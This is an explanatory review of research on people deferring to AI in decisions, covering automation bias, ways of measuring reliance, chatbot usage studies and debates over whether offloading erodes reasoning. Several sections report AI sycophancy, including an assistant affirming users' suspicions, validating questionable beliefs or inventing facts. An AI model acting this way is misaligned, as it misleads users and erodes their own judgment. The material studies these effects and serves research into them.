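# Deferring to AI in joint decisions: summaries, confirmation and people's own reasoning

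## Handing parts of a decision to an AI: the terms and how reliance is measured

People now often use an AI system such as ChatGPT when they make decisions, alone or in a committee. They often ask it to condense the papers, put the options in order, or check a conclusion they have already reached. A decision is joint when the person or group stays responsible for the outcome and the AI contributes material, an ordering or an opinion. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction disagree about how this affects people's own reasoning. People may put the effort they save into the judgment itself, or they may gradually leave the judgment to the AI without deciding to. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA were already asking whether people stop watching their instruments when a computer also monitors them.

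### One panel, forty applications

Suppose a small foundation has money for five grants and receives 40 applications of about twenty pages each. Its three-person panel asks an AI for a one-page summary of every application, then for a ranking of all 40 from strongest to weakest. The panel members meet, argue and settle on five. Before sending the letters, they describe their choice to the AI and ask whether it looks right.

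The summaries and the ranking are secretarial tasks, which support the decision but leave it to the panel. The question at the end is a confirmation request, because the panel has formed a judgment and wants to know whether it is sound. Under full delegation, the panel would tell the AI to pick five and would fund whichever five it picked. The wording of a request does not determine which of these is happening. A panel that asks for a ranking and then funds the top five without opening a file has delegated the decision, even if its members would describe the AI's part as clerical.

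*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may do nearly all of the analysis and leave the decision to a person.

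The panel's summaries belong to the first two stages, because the AI filters what the panel learns about an application by choosing what to include, and interprets the application by condensing it. The ranking is analysis, since it reduces many features of a file to one position in a list. It becomes selection if the panel reads only the top ten, because the AI's ordering alone has then eliminated thirty applicants. The confirmation request concerns the selection stage but is hard to classify, because the panel has already made its selection and the AI gives a second opinion. Under full delegation, the AI makes the selection, and it also carries out the decision if it sends the award letters.

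A request's position on this scale is a poor guide to how much thinking it leaves for people to do. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, distinguish the authority people delegate from the processing the exchange demands of them, and note that one can change without the other. If a panel member asks the AI to explain the statistics in an unfamiliar proposal, she delegates almost no authority but may need half an hour of hard thinking to follow the explanation.

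### Offloading and automation bias

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, defined offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on mathematics problems, uses the term more narrowly, for handing off a small, well-defined part of a task while keeping track of the problem's structure. Below, offloading has this narrower sense of using something outside the head to reduce mental work while keeping control of the task. Shaw and Nave (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, use a separate term, cognitive surrender, for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

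Offloading can be sensible. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, describe it as a comparison in which people should hand over a task when doing it themselves is more demanding than using the tool. The comparison works only if they can estimate how demanding each option is.

Automation bias, a term that Mosier and Skitka used in 1996, is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid failed to flag it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's recommendation without verifying it, or even though their other instruments contradict it. A panel makes an omission error if it never notices that an applicant's budget does not add up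 because the AI's summary left this out. It makes a commission error if it funds an applicant the AI ranked third, even though her file shows that she is ineligible. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, give attention a central role in these errors, so the bias depends partly on where people look and not only on how they weigh what they see.

### Measuring reliance

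*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to an adviser, from reliance, which is acting on the advice. Trust is therefore an attitude and reliance a behaviour. Either can occur without the other. For example, a panel with two days to read 800 pages may rely on summaries it does not much trust. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

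Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. To measure them, experimenters mostly borrow a design from research on human advice, in which a participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. If each of the three answers is either right or wrong, there are eight possible sequences, which researchers have labelled in more than one way. Ten of the 22 studies looked only at whether the final answer was right given the advice. Another ten used a scheme from 2023 that counts only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right.

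| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Label from advice and final answer | Label from the change of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | None |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Wrongly kept own answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Rightly took the AI's answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Wrongly took the AI's answer |
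| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Rightly kept own answer |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | None |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | None |

The choice matters in cases like the top row, where someone makes a mistake, sees the AI make the same mistake and keeps her answer. The older scheme classifies her as over-reliant, although the advice may have had no effect on her.

For example, one member of the panel marks each of the 40 files as fundable or not before seeing the AI's verdicts, and she and the AI agree on 30. After seeing the verdicts, she changes her mind on 4 of the other 10. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for two common scores. Her agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, is 34 out of 40, or 85%. Her switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which she switched to the AI's verdict, is 4 out of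 10, or 40%. The 85% alone could overstate how much she relies on the AI, because 30 of the 34 matches existed before she saw its verdicts.

Suppose the right verdicts are known, and on the 10 disputed files the AI was right 6 times and her first answer was right 4 times. Three of her four changes took her to a right answer and one to a wrong one. When her first answer was wrong and the advice was right, she took the advice in 3 of 6 cases, and this share is her relative AI reliance. When her first answer was right and the advice was wrong, she kept her answer in 3 of 4 cases, and this share is her relative self-reliance. She finishes with 6 of the 10 disputed files right. A colleague who started from the same answers and copied the AI every time would also finish with 6 right, but with a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish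 these two people. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) makes the same objection to judging human-AI teams by their accuracy, since a gain can come from taking correct advice more often or from telling correct and incorrect advice apart. Accuracy is still the most common measure in the review by Raees and Papangelis, used in 16 of the 22 studies.

All of this requires the experimenter to know when the AI is wrong, so experimenters usually plan its errors in advance. In Skitka's first study, 80 students monitored a simulated flight, half of them with an automated aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. The students without an aid faced the same six events, so Skitka could tell whether the aid made people miss more events than they would have without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges, which the students knew were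 reliable. Following such an instruction was a commission error. No similar comparison is possible for these errors, because the students without an aid had no instructions from it to follow.

Shaw and Nave used a variant closer to how people use chatbots. Participants solved reasoning puzzles and could choose whether to open a chat window with an AI assistant, which gave wrong answers on a random selection of the puzzles. The follow rate is the share of consulted answers that people adopted, and the override rate is the share they rejected. Both rates exclude puzzles on which the participant never opened the window, which were nearly half of the puzzles in the first experiment. The wrong answers were also the intuitive ones, so some people who "followed" the AI may already have had that answer in mind. A comparison group working without AI helps account for this on average, but not in individual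 cases. Asking everyone for a first answer would reveal more, but it would also make people think before they see the advice, which many people using a chatbot at work never do. Experiments that ask for a first answer may well understate how much people defer in ordinary use.

The weight of advice measures reliance in numerical judgments. It is the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's figure, divided by the distance between the two. A panel member who scores an application at 60, sees the AI's 80 and ends at 70 has a weight of one half. Researchers can calculate this measure without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show whether the person was wise to move.

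Reliance is harder to measure in the panel's real situation, because nobody knows in advance which five projects deserve the money. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that measures based on agreement and switching assume there is one correct answer and that the person's contribution can be cleanly separated from the machine's. In a long chat, a person may accept the AI's argument but reject its recommendation, or adopt its framing without noticing. They propose measuring how much of the AI's text survives into the final product, how its influence builds over the conversation, and whether people later reach their goals. These proposals are reasonable, but a grant panel might wait years to find out whether it reached its goals.

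### Measuring engagement

A reliance score records what people did with advice, not how much they thought along the way. The simplest way to measure that is to ask them. The NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, covers mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how successful people felt. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), a study of note-taking, used a single rating of mental effort from 1 to 9 and added questions that separate effort due to the difficulty of the material from effort that goes into understanding it. This separation is useful because, if the panel reports less effort with summaries, it may have skipped some thinking or may only have spent less time leafing through appendices.

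Ratings also depend on people noticing their own thinking. In Skitka's study, students with the aid rated their effort no lower than the others did, although they missed more of the six events that the aid did not flag. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025) raises the further problem that people asked about "critical thinking" differ in what they take the phrase to mean. Some of the scales are also new. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) uses four questions written for that study because no validated scale of engagement with AI tools existed.

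Time on task doesn't depend on self-report, but it is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues divide it into writing the prompt, waiting for the model and dealing with the response, and people spend only some of that time thinking about the problem. They also found that people rated their effort lower with AI without a matching drop in completion time, so neither measure can replace the other.

Recall tests measure what people remember of the material afterwards. A panel member who cannot say what the winning project proposes to do probably did not engage with it much. Failing to remember the thirtieth application is weaker evidence of this, since she may have considered it properly and then forgotten it.

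Brain recordings measure reliance on AI less directly than they appear to. An electroencephalography (EEG) study found weaker neural connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) interprets this as a sign of reduced cognitive effort. But composing an essay and steering a model that composes one are different activities, so we would expect their recordings to differ. The recordings alone don't show how carefully the writer judged the model's output.

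Other researchers take the AI away and measure how well people perform alone. This is the best test of whether a skill has lasted or ever formed, and it needs a comparison group that practised without AI. It is less useful for judging the original decision. The panel might have thought hard about these 40 files and still be slower at reading files unaided next year, through lack of practice.

Conversation logs allow larger studies than a laboratory can. Wang and colleagues searched more than 84,000 chats about money and health for repeated requests and requests for clarification, as signs that a response had been hard to process. They do not treat these signs as direct measures of mental load. The signs also appear only when a user follows up, so they miss anyone who misreads a summary and moves on satisfied.

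Of all these things, agreement is the easiest to observe and to over-interpret. If the AI answers yes to the panel's last question and the panel funds its five, the three members may have read every page or none. A member who changes her answer to match the AI's may still be thinking, because she may have weighed its reason and found it better than her own. Conversely, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion can become less careful about its reasoning, so independent agreement at the start does not guarantee scrutiny afterwards. An observer could better test whether the panel was still thinking by planting an error in one summary that the full file would expose, then checking who opened the file.

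## How people come to use an AI to summarise, order and confirm

Evidence on ordinary use comes mostly from conversation logs, since researchers plant errors in summaries only in laboratory experiments. Logs show what people request and how they reply, but rarely whether they opened the original file. Much of the published analysis comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude and has a stake in the results of studying its own users.

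### What people ask for

In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by their main output. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Analyses and summaries made up 6% of work conversations, about the same share as email drafts, and recommendations made up 22% of personal conversations. Explicit requests for summaries are therefore a small part of use, although reports and explanations usually condense something too.

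The index also sorts conversations by how the person and the AI work together. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user asks for a task and then for corrections. Anthropic calls these two types automation. The other three, which it calls augmentation, are refining a piece of work together, learning about something, and validation, in which users get feedback on their own work. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that 52% of conversations in November 2025 were augmentation and 45% were automation. Augmentation had risen slightly by February, which Anthropic (2026) attributes in the March edition to small increases in validation and learning.

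The split between augmentation and automation is a poor guide to deference. Validation, the category closest to a confirmation request, counts as augmentation whatever the user does with the reply. A grant panel that accepts a one-word yes is therefore grouped with a panel that reopens two files after reading the AI's objections. Someone who has a letter translated counts under automation, though she has handed over labour and hardly any judgment.

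### Handing over judgments

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for deference more directly, in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They examined whether a conversation could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does next. One AI model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from none to severe in each category. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The table combines their definitions with the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

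| Category | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI lets a minor error pass: 1 in 60 | The AI validates a questionable belief: 1 in 245 | The AI confirms a delusion or invents facts: 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion: 1 in 70 | The user regularly treats the AI as the arbiter of right and wrong: 1 in 210 | The user leaves moral judgment to the AI systematically: 1 in 2,100 |
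| Action distortion | The user asks for direction on minor decisions: 1 in 47 | The user hands over some significant decisions: 1 in 113 | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life: 1 in 6,000 |

At all levels combined, people handed over or sought direction on a value-laden decision in about 3% of all conversations, and sought a value judgment in about 2%. About 40% of all conversations involved software. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating in at least one category, compared with under 1% of those about software. The scale also doesn't capture most secretarial work. A request to condense forty grant applications would probably be rated "none", no matter how little the panel read afterwards.

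In the conversations rated moderate or severe, users mostly asked for Claude's input themselves. Those who wanted value judgments asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and rarely disputed the answer. Those who delegated actions received complete scripts most often, for example for a message to a partner or a job application. Many replied "perfect" and came back for the next step, though this group pushed back somewhat more often than those seeking value judgments. Where users' beliefs were at stake, the most common mechanism was sycophancy. Claude agreed with what the user already suspected, and most users then built on that agreement.

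Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from harm, since people also defer to doctors, often sensibly. They searched separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgments. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

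Users tended to like these exchanges. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average in each of the three categories. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they had not noticed the beliefs were false. Users' satisfaction at the time is therefore a poor warning sign, and it gives them a reason to come back.

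Approval of this kind could also shape the AI, because companies use people's preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to prompt an AI to take over. On these prompts, choosing answers by their scores didn't substantially change the share in which Claude took over.

### How often users question an answer

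In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined what users write immediately after an AI's answer. They collected 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. In about three quarters of the pairs (368,644), the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's message engaged with it. An AI model labelled each of these messages as checking if the user asked for a source or wrote "are you sure?", challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and accepting if the user carried on without checking or challenging.

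Users checked or challenged the AI's answer in 28.7% of these replies and carried on in the other 71%. Carrying on was labelled as accepting even if the user had looked the claim up elsewhere and found it correct, so the 71% includes people who didn't defer. Accepting is also the least reliable of the three labels. A human reviewer agreed with it in 81% of sampled cases, compared with 89% for checking and 92% for challenging. The data also miss some people who may have deferred, because they exclude every answer to which the user didn't reply.

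Rates also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users checked or challenged the AI in over 70% of exchanges. Such conversations were more common when the user had come for technical help (14%) or information (12%) than for writing (5%). This may be partly because a program that still crashes shows the user that the answer was wrong, while a smooth but slanted summary gives no such sign.

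Users often had little evidence to inspect. Almost a third of the answers invoked research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some platforms may have displayed sources that the released records do not preserve, so the real gap between appeals to authority and sources shown is probably smaller. A user without a link must search for the evidence herself or ask the same AI again, which may or may not test the answer.

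### Approving what an agent proposes

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps and often asks the user for permission, so the user may end up doing little more than pressing "approve". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that repeated requests produce "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is a position paper that draws on users' own accounts and older research on automation, so it makes approval fatigue plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

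We couldn't tell from a high approval rate alone whether anyone read the requests. We would also need to know how often people approve harmful ones.

People who want to review everything an AI produces can find this difficult because there is so much of it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is an extreme case, but even its staff, who are unusually well informed about AI's weaknesses, have had to choose what to leave unread.

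The product people use also seems to affect how much they delegate. In the June edition, Anthropic compared ordinary chat and Cowork, its tool for office tasks, with Claude Code, its agent for programming. When people produced a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Across all outputs, Claude had more freedom to decide in Claude Code, and about two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks. The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. It may partly reflect different people preferring different tools, but a person could plausibly begin to delegate more by switching products, without deciding to trust the AI more.

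### Why the habit forms

People hand over work when they expect to gain from it. Yu and colleagues compared expected with actual gains in a preregistered experiment with 1,237 US adults. Of these, 401 predicted how long 24 short tasks would take them alone and with AI help. The other 836 did the tasks, either alone or with a chat window running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The tasks ranged from naming an Olympic medallist to summarising a long article, and each took less than five minutes. Yu and colleagues discarded wrong and careless answers, so they compared only the time and effort needed for an acceptable result.

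People expected AI to save them about 68 seconds per task, and help from a highly intelligent fellow participant to save them only 17. Average times with and without AI did not differ. People predicted their unaided times accurately, but their predictions for times with AI were almost a minute too short.

People finished the harder tasks about 26 seconds faster with AI. When the 24 tasks were analysed individually, only three were significantly faster with AI: finding ten other words for "enjoy", editing a long text and summarising a long article. A panel facing forty long applications is therefore probably right to expect summaries to save time. People expected AI to save them over two minutes on a logic problem, but they took almost two minutes longer with it, largely because they had to make sense of a wordy answer.

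The effect on effort was more consistent. Effort ratings fell by 0.61 points on a 7-point scale, and the fall was significant for 15 of the 24 tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time, use AI more as a result, and so reinforce the mistake. Their data fit the first part of this explanation well, but the loop is more doubtful because they did not follow anyone from one use to the next. If use reinforced the error, frequent users should misjudge the savings most. In fact, how often people used AI did not predict the size of their error, so experience apparently doesn't correct it either.

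A better model might not make much difference to this for short tasks. GPT-4o took under three seconds to respond, and people spent nearly all their time writing prompts and dealing with the answers. Clearer answers would be easier to read, but people would still have to explain what they want.

More than 70% of exchanges consisted of one prompt and one answer, and 18.5% of prompts were the task instructions, copied and pasted. Pasting did not save significant time, but it lowered effort ratings by a further 0.14 points.

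Others used the AI but made the decisions themselves. In a trolley problem, participants had to decide whether to divert a runaway trolley and justify their choice. One person asked for three reasons to save ten students and three to save five retired doctors, which left the choice open. Some participants wrote the gist of an article themselves and asked the AI to expand it. Another asked why a summary had left out a university's struggles with its AI policy, a question that only someone who had read the article could ask. Yu and colleagues describe these cases without counting them, so their account doesn't show how common such use is.

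### Whether help turns into deference

A common worry is that people who start by asking an AI for summaries will end up adopting its verdicts. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and record how often they check or overrule the AI. Each of the existing records covers only part of this.

| Evidence | Who is compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Rated conversations, late 2024 to late 2025 (Sharma and colleagues) | Whoever rated a conversation in each month | Moderate and severe potential became more common |
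| Directive conversations in January, August and November 2025 (Anthropic, January edition) | Separate samples of conversations | 27%, then 39%, then 32% |
| Length of time since signing up (Anthropic, March edition) | Users of six months or more with newer users | Longer-standing users delegate less and refine work with Claude more |
| Course of a single conversation (Sharma and colleagues) | The same user, within one conversation | Requests for verdicts and scripts mostly stay steady; distorted beliefs mostly escalate |
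| Staff at Anthropic (Wilmers and colleagues) | The same employees over time | Output rises as they adopt new AI tools |

The increase that Sharma and colleagues found is the best evidence for drift. It also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics cannot fully explain it. But the people giving ratings may have changed, which could produce an increase even if no individual changed their habits. As Claude made fewer plain mistakes, for instance, fewer users would have had a failure to report, and other conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated. User populations can shift quickly. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because of student holidays and new sign-ups.

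Long-standing users delegate less than newer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if regular use generally led to deference. Their conversations also succeed more often, by about 4 percentage points after adjusting for the task, model, country and other factors, although Claude itself judged the success. This is weak evidence against a drift towards deference, because early adopters differ from later ones and disappointed users have left. Those who stayed might also have been even more involved when they started.

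In its June edition, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their own sessions. People who handed over whole tasks more often were about as likely as others to say they learn more with AI. But the sessions came from a few weeks in May and June, so the survey compares heavy and light delegators without showing how people came to delegate heavily. Anthropic also notes that people can lose skills while saying they learn more.

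Only the last two rows of the table follow the same people over time. A single conversation is too short to reveal a habit that forms over months. The employee records cover a longer period, but they measure output, not how closely employees examined it. If each person's agents produce more but reading time stays the same, a larger share of the output will go unread. Employees may then defer more because they lack time, even if they trust the AI no more than before.

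## Three views of what this reliance does to people's reasoning

Records of use show how much work people hand to an AI, but not whether they reason less as a result. Psychologists, philosophers and interface researchers give three main answers. On the displacement view, the AI's answer replaces thinking people would otherwise have done, and they get worse at that kind of thinking through lack of practice. On the division-of-labour view, people have limited attention and are right to give less of it to work that something else does well. On the design view, either can happen, depending on when and in what form the AI's output reaches people. Many writers draw on more than one of these views.

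### Reliance displaces reasoning

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, start from dual-process theories, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. In these theories, System 1, which is fast and intuitive, produces an answer first. If the person notices a conflict or feels unsure, System 2, which is slow and deliberate, starts up and may correct it. Otherwise the first answer stands. Shaw and Nave object that such theories assume all thinking happens in the brain. Their tri-system theory adds System 3, reasoning that an AI does outside the brain and that people can use to support or replace their own thinking.

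A person can then reach an answer by several routes. Suppose a member of the grant panel must judge whether an applicant's budget is realistic. If she thinks the staff costs look low, has the AI add them up and weighs the total herself, she is offloading, because she reasons for herself before and after the AI contributes. If she has only a vague first impression, asks the AI whether the budget is realistic and adopts its yes as her own view, she has surrendered. If she pastes in the file unread and copies the verdict onto her score sheet, she is on what Shaw and Nave call autopilot, using neither intuition nor deliberation. They also allow for mixed routes, in which she may verify the AI's answer before adopting it, or adopt it and find a justification afterwards. After many such exchanges, her first impressions may begin to follow the AI's answers.

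Surrender differs from ordinary laziness because the panel member doesn't decide to skip a check; nothing prompts her to consider one. People usually start to deliberate when they sense that something is off, and Shaw and Nave argue that a fluent, confident answer weakens that sense. The AI's answer becomes the default, and the panel member needs a reason to depart from it. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people who surrender don't recognise that they have handed the decision over. The theory therefore implies that they will feel confident even when they are wrong.

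The routes are easier to define than to tell apart in people's behaviour. When they analysed their experiments, Shaw and Nave counted people who overrode a wrong answer and answered correctly as offloading, and people who followed it as surrendering, even if they had checked it carefully first.

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, argue that tri-system theory faces significant problems as it stands. They prefer the idea of System 0, in which AI shapes people's thinking before they begin to deliberate. System 0 fits summaries better than surrender does, since a panel member can reason hard about a summary and never consider the fact it left out. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, extend the worry beyond single answers, arguing that people can let AI form and maintain their beliefs, which then affects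 how they act and what else they believe.

In *Extended virtue epistemology*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2018) reaches a similar conclusion, that intellectual virtues cannot extend into a device. He accepts that a phone can become part of someone's cognitive abilities if she uses it as fluently as her own memory, and that she can gain knowledge this way. But intellectual virtues have to govern how she uses those abilities. A scientist who double-checks her data because she cares about the truth, for example, is exercising the virtue of conscientiousness. Unlike abilities, which people can acquire without reflection, virtues require conscious reflection and a desire for the truth. A child who avoids jumping to conclusions only because a parent keeps questioning her does not yet have the corresponding virtue. Once she values the habit herself, her careful judgments are mainly her own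 achievement and no longer partly the parent's.

Pritchard applies this to AI in an interview with his fellow philosopher Aaron James. His paper on the subject is titled *Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will*. He argues that people develop intellectual virtues by reading, reasoning and arguing, and that an AI that writes the essay removes the need to do any of these. They then gradually lose the qualities they need to use the AI well. This loss is a prediction about behaviour, and the argument that nobody can offload a virtue doesn't establish it. Someone who spends her afternoons checking AI-written reports for mistakes may be exercising conscientiousness more than she did before.

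An older argument, from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), concerns industrial plants run by computers. Designers automate what they can, which leaves the human operator mainly to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Operators who no longer run the process by hand lose the skill of doing so, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Classroom lessons don't make up for this, because people build working knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Operators who only monitor also lack an up-to-date sense of the plant's condition. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get one.

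Bainbridge also finds it ironic that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working properly. She asks which of the computer's decisions the operator should accept if human judgment was not good enough to make them.

A grant panel could end up in a similar position if it lets an AI settle the clear cases and reads only the disputed ones. It would keep the hardest judgments but lose the routine reading that taught its members what a good application looks like. Members with ten years of reading experience might cope well, and their success would hide the problem. Bainbridge reports the same concern about plants that depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire their skills. The comparison is weaker on timing, because an operator may have to act within minutes, while a panel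 can usually stop and open the file.

### Handing work over is a sensible division of labour

Defenders of offloading argue that reading time is limited. A panel member who spends an hour on the appendices of a hopeless application has one less hour to compare the two strongest. The fair comparison is therefore between the summaries and the reading she would actually have done, much of it tired skimming. On the cost-benefit account of offloading, to which Risko and Gilbert's 2016 review is central, people consider how likely each option is to succeed as well as how much effort it takes.

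Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI* argues that handing mechanical work to AI can free people's attention for more substantive thinking. A writer who no longer labours over formatting, for example, can ask whether her argument is true. The essay applies John Stuart Mill's test, which compares the worth of two kinds of activity by asking people who have experienced both, and holds that most people who have moved beyond mechanical work do not prefer it. It concedes that AI can also make people passive, and accepts offloading only when it preserves their capacities.

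Another defence is that people have coped well with earlier forms of offloading. In *Let's not miss the tipping point*, the philosopher Martin Lenz (2026) describes this as a common reply to fears about lost skills. He also thinks Victor Kumar makes a neat point by linking offloading to reading, which people usually contrast with AI use. Lenz still worries about deskilling. The defence works only if AI resembles the earlier tools in the relevant ways.

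Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give a more specific reason to expect limited harm. They accept that people who leave work to an AI may lose particular skills or never acquire them. But they doubt that basic cognitive abilities will erode, because these seem hard to change. Cognitive training, for example, mostly improves performance on the trained task. This suggests that a lack of practice may barely lower general ability, though this does not strictly follow.

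The cost-benefit account handles delayed harm less well. The panel member saves effort today, but the effects of her lack of practice may appear only years later, or in a successor who never learned the work, so she could choose reasonably each time and still end up worse off.

A more radical defence is that the reasoning has not left the person. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that parts of the environment can play an active role in thinking and so belong to the mind. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells their best-known example, in which two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers hold that both already believed the museum was there, Inga through her memory and Otto through his notebook.

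Their reasoning rests on the parity principle, which holds that an outside resource counts as part of the thinking for as long as it does the same job as a process in the brain. *From computers to cultivation* pairs this with a complementarity principle, under which an outside resource can also count because it adds something the brain lacks. Pencil and paper, for instance, let people multiply very large numbers. Clark applies the general idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that combine biological and non-biological parts. On this approach, testing a panel member without her AI is like testing Otto without his notebook, because it measures only one part of the system that made the decision.

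Otto's case supports less than it first seems to. Clark and Chalmers point out that Otto always has the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry earlier, though they are less sure that this is necessary. An AI's verdict on a new application lacks this last feature, because the panel member has never considered that verdict before. The automatic trust that helps to make the notebook part of Otto's mind is also very close to what Shaw and Nave call surrender, so the two sides could agree about everything a person did and still disagree about whether the thinking was hers.

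Counting the AI as part of someone's mind does not remove the practical worry either. *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, a 2026 conference talk, accepts that students will come to use AI as naturally as their own memory, but argues that this will make them less inclined to develop their own abilities.

On the view from epistemology, people do stop relying on their own reasoning, and sometimes they should. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that someone who conscientiously judges that another person is more likely to reach the truth on some question should adopt the other person's belief. That belief should replace their own reasons on the question rather than being added to them.

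Replacing them can make sense. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a panel member is right on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the AI will be right on about 27 of those. If she always follows the AI, she will get 90 right. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements but cannot tell which answers are wrong, she will get about 80. Overruling helps only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it, so she needs some way to recognise the AI's mistakes.

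Critics such as Jennifer Lackey reply that people who have set their own reasons aside have no way to notice when an authority is badly wrong. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that an AI's lack of beliefs and intentions does not rule out its being an authority in this sense. But Zagzebski's argument also requires a person to have grounds for thinking that the source is better than she is on the question at hand. In the Wharton article, Shaw points out that human experts know one field and show when they are unsure, which prompts people to evaluate what they hear. An AI answers on almost any subject and shows few signs of doubt, so its users have less to go on when deciding whether to defer.

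Shaw and Nave write that surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be the best choice, for example in assessing risks. But they are still concerned that people may not know when or why they have deferred. Not knowing matters less if the AI is reliably better at the task, and more if the person has to explain the decision to a rejected applicant.

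Deference also helps less when a question is not purely factual. An AI may predict better than the panel which projects will finish on time, but the panel still has to decide what the foundation should value. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) draws on work in economics that separates prediction from judgment, which is knowing what to want and what counts as success. When AI makes prediction cheaper, human judgment becomes more valuable for some tasks and less for others. A defender of division of labour therefore cannot assume that people will always have a more important part of the job left to do.

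### The arrangement of the exchange decides

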